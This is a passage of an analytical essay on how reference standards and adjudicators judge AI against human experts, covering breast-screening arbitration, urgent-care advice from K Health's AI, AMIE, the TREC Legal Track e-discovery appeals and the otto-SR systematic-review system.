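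The senior readers dismissed the other 1,290 women, in 54% of cases because earlier mammograms showed no notable change. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of their reviews. De Vries and colleagues see this as a sign that experienced readers can quickly override the AI, but it could also mean that the readers overlooked faint cancers. The team doesn't yet have the three-year follow-up that could distinguish the two. The readers recalled 4.1% of the women they reviewed, and 20% of those recalled had cancer. Both figures are close to Stockholm's for women flagged only by the AI. But 20% is also close to the 21.9% for the Aberdeen centre's ordinary recalls, so the Aberdeen results don't show the large gap between AI and human flags found in Stockholm.

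*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in Strasbourg that gives some evidence on whether mistrust is to blame. Four radiologists acted as second readers and made the final decisions on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each mammogram came with marks from a first reader, chosen at random to be the AI or a radiologist. The researchers also randomised whether to reveal which it was, and drew all the marks in the same style.

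The second readers dismissed 13 correct AI flags and no correct human ones. They knew the source of the flag in seven of the 13 cases and did not in six. If mistrust of the AI had been the main cause, most of the dismissals should have come when they knew the source. Thirteen cases are too few to rule mistrust out, but the even split suggests that the cancers were hard to recognise, which hiding the source from adjudicators would not fix. The cancers were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm.

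Second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew who had made them, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. After adjusting for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. Most of this advantage came from rejecting the AI's false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms. The radiologists had no earlier mammograms, and cancer was far more common than in real screening, so the rates would differ in practice.

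### Recalls that arbiters are right to refuse

Arbiters decide whether to recall a woman, not whether she has cancer. A recall means more tests and worry for a woman who is probably healthy, so arbiters have to weigh missed cancers against needless recalls. Of the 8,732 cases that Warren and colleagues' arbiters reviewed, 8,148 involved healthy women.

Those arbiters rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false flags as well as the 93 correct ones. If they had accepted all 2,400, only 3.9% of these recalls would have been women with cancer, compared with 20% of the women actually recalled in the human-and-AI pairing. Even then, not all of the 93 cancers would have been found, because the AI had marked the wrong place in many of them. Refusing these recalls was reasonable, even though some of the women had cancer.

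The Stockholm panel, however, accepted a yield of 3.4% when a single radiologist had flagged the case. This isn't directly comparable with Warren and colleagues' figures, because they counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. But the figures show why a panel's decision not to recall cannot be taken to mean that there is no cancer. Researchers who want to know which rater was right should ask the arbiters how strongly they suspect cancer, as well as whether they would recall. Warren and colleagues collected a score from 1 to 5 for each breast, with recall starting at 3, so they could in principle distinguish a 1 from a 2 even though neither led to recall.

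### Cancers that nobody could see

A cancer diagnosed later may not have been visible on the earlier mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists review the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists found no sign of cancer in 82 of the women (69%). A reference standard based on later diagnoses still marks an arbiter wrong for clearing one of these women.

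The AI can also get credit for flagging a cancer by chance. It marks something on 7% of healthy women's mammograms, so by chance it would mark about 26 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers in Warren and colleagues' data, compared with the roughly 105 it did mark. Checking the location of each mark removes most of the chance flags. Kelly and colleagues report that the program flagged 25% of interval cancers, and that 58% of those flags were on the exact lesion. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers on a type of mammogram that combines images from several angles. The AI marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11, so counting flagged women would credit it with 59% of the cancers instead of 35%. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a study of 306,839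 British mammograms, a program flagged 41.2% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers, but that figure alone doesn't show how many marks were in the right place.

Follow-up can also understate the AI's performance. Warren and colleagues' 352 screen-detected cancers are on the list of known cancers only because the original readers flagged them and the programme recalled the women. The two human readers therefore scored 100% on this group before arbitration, and the AI could at best match them. If the AI flagged a tumour that both readers had missed, it got credit only if doctors diagnosed the tumour within 39 months. A slower-growing tumour would count as a false alarm.

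Waiting for symptoms is also a poor way to check a flag if another test could check it sooner. MRI can reveal tumours that a mammogram does not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women with negative mammograms whose cancer risk an AI rated as high. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

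## Urgent care: doctors re-judging an AI's advice and a colleague's

Researchers who compare advice on everyday complaints usually ask other doctors to judge it, because the patient's outcome seldom shows whether the advice was right. Most sore throats, for example, clear up whatever the doctor prescribes. In breast screening, by contrast, a biopsy can eventually show whether an arbiter was right to dismiss a mammogram.

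In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) had doctors re-judge the advice that an AI and a colleague gave for the same visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online clinic for problems that need prompt care but are not emergencies. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat run by software from K Health. The software's model combines the answers with the patient's medical record, ranks the possible diagnoses and suggests prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. A doctor then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. The doctors could read the AI's suggestions, but only by scrolling down the screen, and the researchers don't know how often they did.

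The study covers 461 visits from June and July 2024 for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. An automatic rule classed a visit as concordant only if the AI and the doctor matched on diagnosis group, drug and dose, kind of laboratory tests, and referrals. It classed 262 visits as concordant and 199 as disputed.

Four doctors, each with at least ten years' experience, acted as adjudicators. They reviewed all 199 disputes and a random 85 of the concordant visits, since agreement cases can hide shared errors. Two of them worked separately on each visit for about 20 minutes, reading the patient's answers, a transcript of the video call and both sets of advice. They graded the AI and the doctor on this scale:

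| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Ordering a urine culture for a patient with repeated urinary infections |
| Reasonable | Ordering a throat culture when the signs make strep throat unlikely |
| Inadequate | Prescribing antibiotics for a viral cold |
| Potentially harmful | Not sending a patient with COVID-19 and shortness of breath to an emergency department |

If the two adjudicators' grades for either the AI or the doctor were more than one step apart, a third adjudicator graded the visit and all three discussed it. They did not have to agree, and each recorded a final grade.

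### From 284 reviewed visits to all 461

Disputes made up 70% of the visits that the adjudicators reviewed, but only 43% of the visits in the study. To correct for this, Zeltzer and colleagues counted each of the 85 reviewed concordant visits as 262/85 = 3.08 visits and each dispute as one. They split each visit's weight equally among its adjudicators, so one adjudicator's grade counted as 1.54 visits in a concordant case with two reviewers and as a third of a visit in a dispute with three. The weights add up to 461, the number of visits in the study.

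The weighted totals are sums of adjudicators' votes, rounded here to whole visits:

| AI's grade | Doctor optimal | Doctor reasonable | Doctor inadequate | Doctor potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 269 | 25 | 50 | 12 |
| Reasonable | 12 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Inadequate | 26 | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Potentially harmful | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The AI's advice was optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' in 67.1%. The AI's advice got the better grade in 20.8% of visits, the doctor's in 11.3%, and the two got the same grade in 67.9%. The AI gave potentially harmful advice less often than the doctors (2.8% vs. 4.6%), though the confidence intervals overlap.

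The weights matter a good deal. If adjudicators gave both sides the same grade whenever the advice matched, the AI got the better grade in 96 of the 199 disputes, the doctors did in 52, and 51 were ties. Without weights, the AI would have been ahead in 34% of the 284 reviewed visits and the doctors in 18%.

On the same assumption, the 10-point gap in optimal advice also comes entirely from the disputes, and the sample of concordant visits affects only the level of the two scores. The AI and the doctor received the same grade below "optimal" in 44 visits, so at most 44 of the 262 concordant visits can have been joint errors of this kind. If the researchers had assumed that all concordant advice was optimal, they could have reported scores as high as 86.6% for the AI and 76.7% for the doctors. Checking every concordant visit would have removed the sampling error in these levels, but at 20 minutes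 a review it would have added about 118 hours to the 228 that the adjudicators spent.

In the 51 ties, a quarter of the disputes, the AI and the doctor gave different advice that was equally good or equally bad. This can easily happen when a difference in dose is enough to count as a dispute. Unlike the question of whether an artery contains a clot, the question of how to treat a sore throat can have more than one acceptable answer.

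### What each side did better

Adjudicators wrote down their reasons for the 111 visits in which the two grades differed and at least one was inadequate or worse. The AI had the better grade in 71 of these and the doctor in 40. The main reasons, as shares of the 111, were:

| AI better | Share | Doctor better | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor omitted tests, or treated without them | 22.8% | AI sent the patient to an emergency department needlessly | 8.0% |
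| Doctor departed from guidelines, for example with antibiotics for a virus | 16.3% | Patient's account changed between the chat and the call | 6.2% |
| Doctor did not refer the patient for in-person care | 15.2% | AI did not refer the patient for in-person care | 5.9% |
| Doctor overlooked a warning sign | 4.4% | AI's diagnosis was wrong, for example about something visible on video | 4.4% |

Several of the doctors' advantages come from giving their advice after the AI. The AI's advice was fixed once the chat ended, while the doctor could use the consultation to ask again about shortness of breath or look at a red eye. This makes the AI's lead more impressive if the grades are right.

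The AI's lead varied widely by complaint, however. Among patients with urinary symptoms, the AI had the better grade in 40.8% of visits and the doctor in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, the AI had the better grade in 15.9% and the doctor in 11.7%, and for vaginal symptoms each had the better grade in 14.4%. Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of the visits but accounted for roughly 28 of the 44 visits in the AI's net lead. Without them, the AI would have been ahead in about 16% of visits and the doctors in 12%.

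One habit, treating urinary infections without first ordering a culture, may explain much of this. In Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), Joshua Pevnick, one of the study's senior authors, says the AI was especially good at flagging urinary infections that might resist antibiotics and suggesting a culture before treatment. If some of the clinic's 18 doctors routinely prescribed without one, the adjudicators would have marked the same omission repeatedly. That would be a useful finding about urinary infections, but weaker evidence about medical judgement in general.

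### What "optimal" measures

The adjudicators' instructions defined optimal management as an appropriate diagnosis with treatment that follows clinical guidelines. Adjudicators were to start from the guidelines but could allow for circumstances, such as a patient about to travel.

Using guidelines this way makes sense because experts write them before any dispute arises, from evidence that a single adjudicator could not collect in 20 minutes. Guidelines also cover harms that would not appear in the patient's recovery. Someone who takes an unnecessary antibiotic may feel fine a week later, even though the drug has helped resistant bacteria spread.

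But the adjudicators' standard is closer to the AI's than to the doctors'. K Health trained its models on medical records and then added rules based on guidelines, so the AI and the adjudicators partly drew on the same source. If a guideline is wrong for a particular patient, the AI and the adjudicators may both follow it, and a doctor who departed from it gets the lower grade. The doctor's reason for departing from it may also be missing from the transcript. Omitted tests, treatment without tests, departures from guidelines and one smaller category of needless tests account for about 41 of the 64 percentage points in which the AI was better. Missed referrals and overlooked warning signs, which affect patient safety more directly, account for about 20.

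Doctors also interpret the same guidelines differently. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the standard.

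Nobody followed up the patients in Zeltzer and colleagues' study, so the grades cannot be checked against what happened to them. A patient whose doctor skipped a recommended test, for example, may have recovered just as well without it. The 10-point gap measures how much more closely one set of advice matched what experienced doctors thought it should be.

### Adjudicators who knew the source

K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the records and adjudicate the cases. Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic as a joint venture with the company. To limit the sponsor's influence on the conclusions, Dan Zeltzer, an economist at Tel Aviv University, supervised the statistics and led the interpretation and writing with two Cedars-Sinai doctors. K Health checked the draft only for confidential information. These safeguards protect the analysis, but they could not remove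 any bias already in the adjudicators' grades.

Adjudicators could act on such a bias because they knew which advice came from the AI and which from the doctors. The AI's suggestions were in a structured list and the doctors' in a mixture of orders and notes, and Zeltzer and colleagues list the resulting lack of blinding as a limitation. The bias could have worked for or against the AI, because employees may favour their own product, while doctors may distrust advice they know comes from a machine, as the Stockholm panel seems to have done.

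The AI won 96 of the 148 votes and the doctors won 52. If the two had really been level, at 74 each, adjudicators biased towards the AI would have had to turn 22 of the doctors' 74 wins (30%) into wins for the AI, while never making the opposite mistake. That would be a large bias on a question with a plain answer, but it is easier to imagine here. Adjudicators often had to decide whether a plan was "reasonable" or "inadequate", and in 114 of the 199 disputes the first two were at least two steps apart on the AI's advice or the doctor's.

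Shahriar, a hospital doctor, asks in the critique *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* which side gained from the three-way discussions. Zeltzer and colleagues don't report this, although the 114 visits discussed produced half of all the paired grades in the study. They report a kappa of 0.756 between adjudicators, but only for the final grades, after the discussions had increased agreement. The first grades would show how well the adjudicators agreed on their own, and whether the AI was ahead before the discussions.

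The adjudicators had more time than the treating doctor, but they read a transcript instead of watching the video, which may have led them to underrate the doctor's decisions. For example, a doctor who sees that a patient is breathing comfortably may decide against an emergency referral without saying why, and the transcript would show only the patient's complaint of breathlessness.

It is also uncertain whether some doctors scrolled down, read the AI's advice and accepted it when it was good. Any such visits counted as concordant and gave the AI no advantage, as with the American radiologists who had used the AI while reading scans. This probably biases the comparison against the AI, so Zeltzer and colleagues call their result a conservative estimate of how much AI could improve care.

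### The visits that the AI did not answer

When the AI estimates a middling chance that a patient needs an emergency department, it suggests only that the doctor consider a referral and gives none of its ordinary recommendations. This happened in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records (21%), and the researchers excluded those visits. The clinic's staff still had to treat those patients. A reader commenting on Shahriar's critique objects that the AI was not judged on the cases that separate good clinicians from average ones.

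The AI gave optimal advice in about 46 more visits than the doctors did. The study excluded 133 patients for whom the AI made no recommendation. Counting those cases as less than optimal for the AI would eliminate its lead if the patients' clinicians gave optimal advice to 46 of them, or 35%. In the included visits, doctors gave optimal advice 67% of the time.

Penalizing the AI for every case where it gave no advice is harsh, because leaving uncertain cases to a doctor may be what a good assistant should do. On that view, the 77.1% figure fairly describes the advice doctors would receive, but not how the AI would perform if it had to handle every patient alone.

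### Panels that did not know the source

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE, a medical system from Google based on its Gemini models, with doctors on real urgent care patients in Boston. Before their appointments, 98 patients had a text conversation with AMIE. Eight hospital doctors then rated AMIE's possible diagnoses and treatment plan against those of the doctor who saw the patient, with three raters for each case.

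The researchers tried to hide whether each output came from AMIE or a doctor. AMIE usually listed more diagnoses than the doctors, so the researchers cut the longer list to the length of the shorter one. A language model rewrote every treatment plan into the same template of tests, treatment and follow-up, and staff checked 270 of the rewritten plans for changes in meaning. The raters also had to guess which output was the AI's.

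The raters found no significant difference between the AI and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) or safety (p = 1.0) of their plans. They rated the doctors' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective.

This result differs from Zeltzer and colleagues' in more than blinding. AMIE is a different system, the Boston raters judged every visit whether or not the advice differed, and the doctors had a large advantage. Unlike AMIE, they could examine the patient and read the full record, and they also received the transcript of AMIE's conversation with its list of possible diagnoses. In 57% of 44 surveys from doctors who had been able to review that material, the doctor reported that it had definitely or probably changed what they did, so some of the advice credited to the doctors came partly from AMIE.

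The blinding was also incomplete. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of those in which they guessed, against 50% by chance. Hiding the source changed what they were judging, because cutting a list to three could remove the right answer. AMIE had the final diagnosis among its first seven suggestions in 88 cases but among its first three in only 73. A panel could reasonably have judged whether a longer list deserves credit for covering more possibilities or a penalty for being vague.

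Even so, the method would suit Zeltzer and colleagues' data. Staff could put both sets of advice for the 199 disputes into the same template and send them to doctors unconnected with K Health. With two reviewers per visit, this would take about 133 hours of reviewing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the Boston study too, but raters who cannot tell whose advice they are reading have much less chance to favour a sponsor.

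Removing the labels may not be enough to blind reviewers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT with doctors on questions about medicines, and the doctors did better. All three evaluators, who also co-wrote the paper, were formally blinded but could reliably pick out the AI's answers.

In a Kenyan comparison, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), the AI kept its lead when raters did not know the source of the answers. Six experienced family doctors rated answers by five language models and 51 clinicians to 507 written cases. The models scored higher in nine of eleven areas. For agreement with guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. On the severity of possible harm, where higher is better, the clinicians averaged 3.16 and the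 models at least 4.29.

These gaps are too wide for a modest bias to explain, but the models were compared with weaker clinicians. More than half of the clinicians had less than a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand in a workshop at 10 to 15 minutes a case. The models were instructed to use local guidelines, while the clinicians never saw the scoring criteria. Because the cases were written, the clinicians also couldn't ask further questions, which was one of the doctors' strengths in the Cedars-Sinai visits.

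The grading criteria may matter as much as the blinding. In Kenya, the models scored much higher than the clinicians on guidelines but only slightly higher on fitting advice to local culture and resources, where the best model averaged 4.86 and the clinicians 4.33. In Boston, the doctors did better on cost and practicality. Zeltzer and colleagues used a single grade and credited the AI for recommending tests that doctors had left out. A panel that graded cost separately might have counted some of those tests against it.

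In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians each reviewed 80 past visits at the University of Pennsylvania's clinics. For each visit they saw a list of diagnoses and orders, which came at random from one of two versions of a model or from the visit itself. They marked the items they disagreed with and any that were missing, rather than giving an overall grade. The number of objections to the diagnoses was equivalent for the models and the original clinicians, to within one per visit, but the orders did not meet that standard. Blinding is easier to maintain with a bare list, which gives few clues to its author. However, the researchers had trained the models to predict what clinicians would do, so they could expect a tie at best.

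It is still unclear how much knowing the source changes doctors' ratings. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had five doctors in Israel rate 75 AI answers to their own clinical questions knowing the source, and another 75 without knowing it. The median rating was 4 out of 5 both times. However, the doctors had questioned the AI themselves in the first round and received prepared answers in the second, and only the second included answers written by people. The experiment therefore can't show whether knowing the source biases a comparison between an AI and a colleague, which Zeltzer and colleagues' adjudicators had to make.

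## Lawsuits and systematic reviews: who decides that a document is relevant

Lawyers who search a company's files for a lawsuit start from a sentence or two describing what to look for, while doctors who re-judge urgent-care advice can start from clinical guidelines. In American civil cases, one side can ask the other for every document on a subject, such as the shredding of records, and somebody then has to decide which documents the request covers. Lawyers call these documents "responsive", which here means relevant. People read every document in a manual review, but in a computer-assisted review they read a small share and software uses their decisions to sort the rest.

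Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. F1 combines the two into one score, which is closer to the lower of them.

### A senior lawyer who defines relevance

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lets teams test search methods on the same documents. In 2009 its Legal Track simulated a lawsuit. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues) reports that eleven teams searched 569,034 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents responding to seven requests.

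For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority decided what counted as relevant. The role was based on the lawyer who must certify to a court that a client has handed over everything, so the Topic Authority could consider legal strategy as well as the subject of an email. Teams could question this lawyer for up to ten hours. The TREC Legal Track later published the Topic Authorities' reflections, in which many said they were surprised by how little the teams had consulted them.

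Each team then marked every email as relevant or not. The organisers drew random samples from the emails that teams had selected and from those that no team had selected. Law students and lawyers from document-review firms labelled the 49,285 sampled documents, using guidelines that recorded the Topic Authority's views. Each team received the labels for its requests and could appeal any of them to the Topic Authority with written reasons. The Topic Authority's ruling was final, and labels that nobody appealed stood.

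The appeals exposed some very bad labelling. One first-round reviewer had marked 64% of a batch as relevant, while the other batches for that request averaged 9%, perhaps because the reviewer thought the task covered all seven requests at once. The organisers threw the batch out.

### Who chooses the appeals

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, count 2,976 appealed documents. The Topic Authorities overturned the first-round label on 2,652 of them, or 89%. But the teams had picked which disputes to appeal. Hedin and colleagues' counts show how much this matters for the two most successful teams, the University of Waterloo and the legal search company H5:

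| Subject of the request (team) | Disputes with first-round labels | Appealed | Won | Won, as a share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals (Waterloo) | 497 | 473 | 462 | 93% |
| Deals under an accounting rule (Waterloo) | 912 | 699 | 576 | 63% |
| Financial forecasts (Waterloo) | 291 | 205 | 191 | 66% |
| Destroying or keeping documents (H5) | 240 | 234 | 200 | 83% |
| Football and gambling (Waterloo) | 206 | 115 | 107 | 52% |
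| Total | 2,146 | 1,726 | 1,536 | 72% |

Waterloo and H5 won 89% of their appeals but only 72% of their disputes. In the disputes they did not appeal, the first-round label stood unless another team appealed it. Waterloo and H5 may not have appealed because they thought the label was right, or because they ran out of time.

Other teams made few appeals. On a request about financial analysts, a company called Logik disagreed with the first-round labels on 2,517 documents and appealed none. The organisers concluded that nobody should rely on the scores for that request. Across all runs, teams that appealed more of their disputes improved their scores more (correlation 0.86). Hedin and colleagues point out that a team with a good grasp of the Topic Authority's view would both search better and win more appeals, so the correlation doesn't show that appealing caused the gain.

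The process was also one-sided, because the Topic Authority knew that a team was contesting the label and read the team's reasons, while the first-round reviewer had no chance to reply. A few wrong rulings could distort the results because the organisers sampled only a small fraction of the emails that no team had selected. On the request about prepay deals, each email in this sample stood for about 290 in the collection, and the estimated number of relevant emails was only 1,524. If the Topic Authority had wrongly rejected just five relevant emails from this sample, the corrected estimate would be nearly 3,000 and Waterloo's recall about 40% instead of 78%.

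A team gained nothing by appealing a label that matched its own, so errors that every team shared with the first-round reviewers stayed in the standard. The same happens in discrepant analysis and in the Potsdam simulation of document sorting.

Sampling the agreements reveals such errors, but it magnifies the labellers' mistakes when relevant documents are rare. In a separate 2009 task without appeals, reviewers labelled samples from 6.9 million documents released by tobacco companies. For one request, earlier labels had given an estimate of about 95 relevant documents in the whole collection, and the new ones gave 26,404. Three documents, each standing for about 8,000, accounted for most of the increase. The organisers read them and thought all three labels were wrong. Those three labels, out of 1,500, had made every system's recall look close to zero. One suggestion at the conference was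 to re-check the few labels that carry the most weight before publishing any scores.

### Computer-assisted review against manual review

In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) used the first-round labels as a stand-in for manual review. They scored these labels, along with the results from Waterloo and H5, against the final labels after the appeals.

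| Subject of the request | Computer-assisted: recall / precision | Manual: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepay deals | 77.8% / 91.2% | 75.6% / 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% / 88.4% | 79.9% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% / 69.2% | 25.2% / 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% / 84.4% | 36.9% / 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% / 90.7% | 79.0% / 89.0% |
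| Average | 76.7% / 84.7% | 59.3% / 31.7% |

The average difference in precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall is not statistically significant. Grossman and Cormack conclude that the results refute the "myth" that reading every document is the most effective method.

The law students' precision was only 5%, even though they correctly rejected about 96% of the irrelevant emails. The collection held some 567,000 irrelevant emails, so a 4% false-alarm rate produced about 22,000 wrong selections, compared with about 1,150 correct ones. Waterloo avoided this problem by having people look only at the emails that its software ranked as likely to be relevant. These reviewers checked every document the team submitted, spending about 118 hours on four requests. The comparison is therefore between people who read everything and people who read what software chose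 for them.

Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven teams because they expected those two to make the best case, and they corrected their significance tests for the choice. Other teams that used software did badly. One found 17% of the relevant emails on prepay deals, with a precision of 12%. Grossman and Cormack also had a part in the results, since Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry and Grossman was the Topic Authority who ruled on H5's appeals.

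William Webber, a researcher in information retrieval, responded with *Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review*. He said their article had inspired the paper, according to a quotation in Durusau's *How accurate can manual review be?* (2011). Webber re-analysed the TREC data, and the lawyer and blogger Ralph Losey took the re-analysis to show that human review is better than machine review and that the quality of the reviewers matters most. OrcaTec (2012), a company that sells software for such searches, disputed both points.

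The table partly supports the point about quality. Professional reviewers found 25% of the relevant emails about financial forecasts and 79% of those about football, where they did as well as Waterloo. The first-round reviewers varied in quality, so their average is weak evidence of what a well-supervised team could do. But the first claim is overstated, since manual review was not significantly better on any measure for any of the five requests.

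### Two standards for the same 5,000 documents

An earlier comparison by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), which Grossman and Cormack describe in detail, shows how much the results depend on who sets the standard. Two teams of professional reviewers re-read a random sample of 5,000 documents that lawyers had already reviewed for the US Department of Justice's inquiry into the merger of Verizon and MCI. The two teams disagreed on 1,487 of them, a kappa of about 0.24. Oot himself, a senior Verizon litigator, then ruled on the 1,487. He knew the case but had not taken part in the original review, and he ruled without knowing the original labels.

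The published percentages imply that Oot, a litigator, rejected about three-quarters of the documents that only one team had marked relevant, at nearly the same rate for both teams. He sided with the first team in about 53% of the disputes, so his rulings barely separated the two. The percentages also imply that the resulting standard had about 955 relevant documents. Oot had approved only about 375 of these, and the other 580 counted as relevant because both teams had marked them so. He never saw those 580, and given how many of the disputed documents he rejected, he might well have rejected some of them too.

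Two computer systems classified the same documents. One had learned partly from Oot's rulings, so the researchers could not fairly use those rulings to score the systems. Instead, they scored them against the company's original selection of documents for the government, which included only about 490 of the 5,000.

| | F1 against Oot's standard | F1 against the original production |
|---|---|---|
| First human team | 68.0% | 28.1% |
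| Second human team | 66.7% | 27.2% |
| First computer system | not scored | 34.1% |
| Second computer system | not scored | 37.8% |

The computers outscored the human teams by 6 to 11 points. Grossman and Cormack call the comparison inconclusive because changing the standard moved the human teams' scores by about 40 points.

### Mistakes or differences of opinion

A first-round label that contradicts the Topic Authority is wrong by definition, but the reviewer may have been careless or may have read the request differently. Grossman and Cormack went through 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the TREC requests, and sorted them by how the reviewer could have gone wrong:

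| Kind of error | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on any reasonable reading | 137 | An email about an $80 fantasy football debt, for the request on football |
| Wrong only under the Topic Authority's guidelines | 67 | An automatic warning that a mailbox is nearly full, for the request on destroying documents |
| Debatable even under the guidelines | 7 | A joke that mentions Monday night football in passing |

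The mailbox warning includes an instruction to delete unneeded items, and Grossman, as Topic Authority, had decided that this made it relevant. Another lawyer could reasonably have decided otherwise. So nearly a third of the missed documents counted as errors only because one person had judged them relevant.

Grossman and Cormack's paper on inconsistent labels repeated the exercise for all seven requests. They took up to 50 overturned labels of each kind from each request and marked every document as clearly relevant, clearly not relevant, or arguable. They found the Topic Authority clearly right on nearly 90% of the documents and clearly wrong on about 5%. About 5% were arguable, though they had expected most to be. They conclude that human error causes most disagreements.

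This is good evidence that many first-round reviewers were careless. It is weaker evidence that relevance is well defined, because Grossman and Cormack applied the Topic Authorities' own guidelines. They were testing whether a careful reader can follow a given lawyer's definition, and another lawyer might have defined relevance differently.

The definition was not entirely stable either. Cormack disagreed with Grossman's rulings, or found them arguable, on ten documents about destroying records. When Grossman judged the ten again without seeing her earlier rulings, she repeated five, reversed three and called two arguable. These were the ten hardest of about a hundred, so she was probably much more consistent on the rest.

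Grossman and Cormack also estimate that the first-round labels were about 95% accurate, since teams appealed only 5% of them. That estimate depends on the teams having appealed nearly every label they disagreed with, which Logik and several others did not do. The "relevant" labels were also less reliable than the overall estimate suggests, as the Topic Authorities overturned 1,552 of the 5,386 from the first round, or 29%.

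Webber and two other colleagues took the opposing view that relevance is inherently fuzzy and that error explains only part of the disagreement, according to the e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012). Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, then had two people label TREC documents, some from a general description of the topic and some from detailed guidelines. The guidelines did not significantly increase the two people's agreement with each other or with the official labels.

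This result is consistent with both explanations. If relevance is fuzzy, longer instructions may only give reviewers more to interpret, and careless reviewers will be careless with long instructions too. The result is mainly evidence against a third explanation, that reviewers disagree because they haven't been told clearly enough what to look for. But with only two labellers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

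### Medical reviews, where the answer is on the page

Researchers who write systematic reviews also search large collections for relevant documents. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a medical question and combines their results. The researchers first screen thousands of citations for eligible studies, then extract data from each study, such as the number of patients in each group.

otto-SR, which researchers introduced in 2025, does both jobs with large language models. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level researchers, using a different kind of reference standard for each job:

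| Task | Reference standard | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | The original authors' decisions after reading the full texts | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
| Extracting 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | The original authors' data after blinded adjudication | Accuracy 93.1% | Accuracy 79.7% |

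The extraction figures imply a minimum for how often the adjudicated standard favoured the system over the human researchers, assuming that both extracted the same data. The researchers were wrong on 20.3% of the data points and the system on 6.9%. Let J be the percentage on which both were wrong. The system alone was then right on 20.3 − J and the researchers alone on 6.9 − J, so the system's share of the disputes that one side got right is

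(20.3 − J) / (27.2 − 2J).

The system won at least 75% of these disputes. That minimum assumes no joint errors, and the share rises as J grows. Unlike the TREC teams' 89%, this figure doesn't depend on either side choosing which disputes to contest.

The 93.1% is less certain, because it depends on which data points the adjudicators checked. If they opened only the studies on which the system and the original authors differed, any error both made would count as a correct answer.

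For screening, the original authors score 100% by definition. If they wrongly rejected an eligible study and the system accepts it, that counts as a false alarm. The system's specificity implies that it accepted up to about 680 citations that the authors did not, and some of those may have been eligible.

A further test suggests how many studies review authors can miss. The researchers ran otto-SR on the 146,276 citations behind 12 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for its strict methods, and two people checked every discrepancy. The system found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64, and it wrongly excluded a median of zero per review. Using the system's studies and data, after human checking, made results in two reviews statistically significant and a result in one review no longer significant.

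The exercise updated the reviews as well as repeating them, so some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, and the original authors didn't necessarily miss all of them. Two human reviewers confirmed that the extra studies were eligible, which is better evidence than the screening scores, but the reviewers never saw studies that both the original authors and the system missed. In a 2026 conference abstract of the same title, Christian Cao of the University of Toronto calls the system's performance "superhuman". The extraction results and the extra studies support that description relative to the people the system was compared with, but the screening scores show only that it reproduced the original authors' choices better than the other researchers did.

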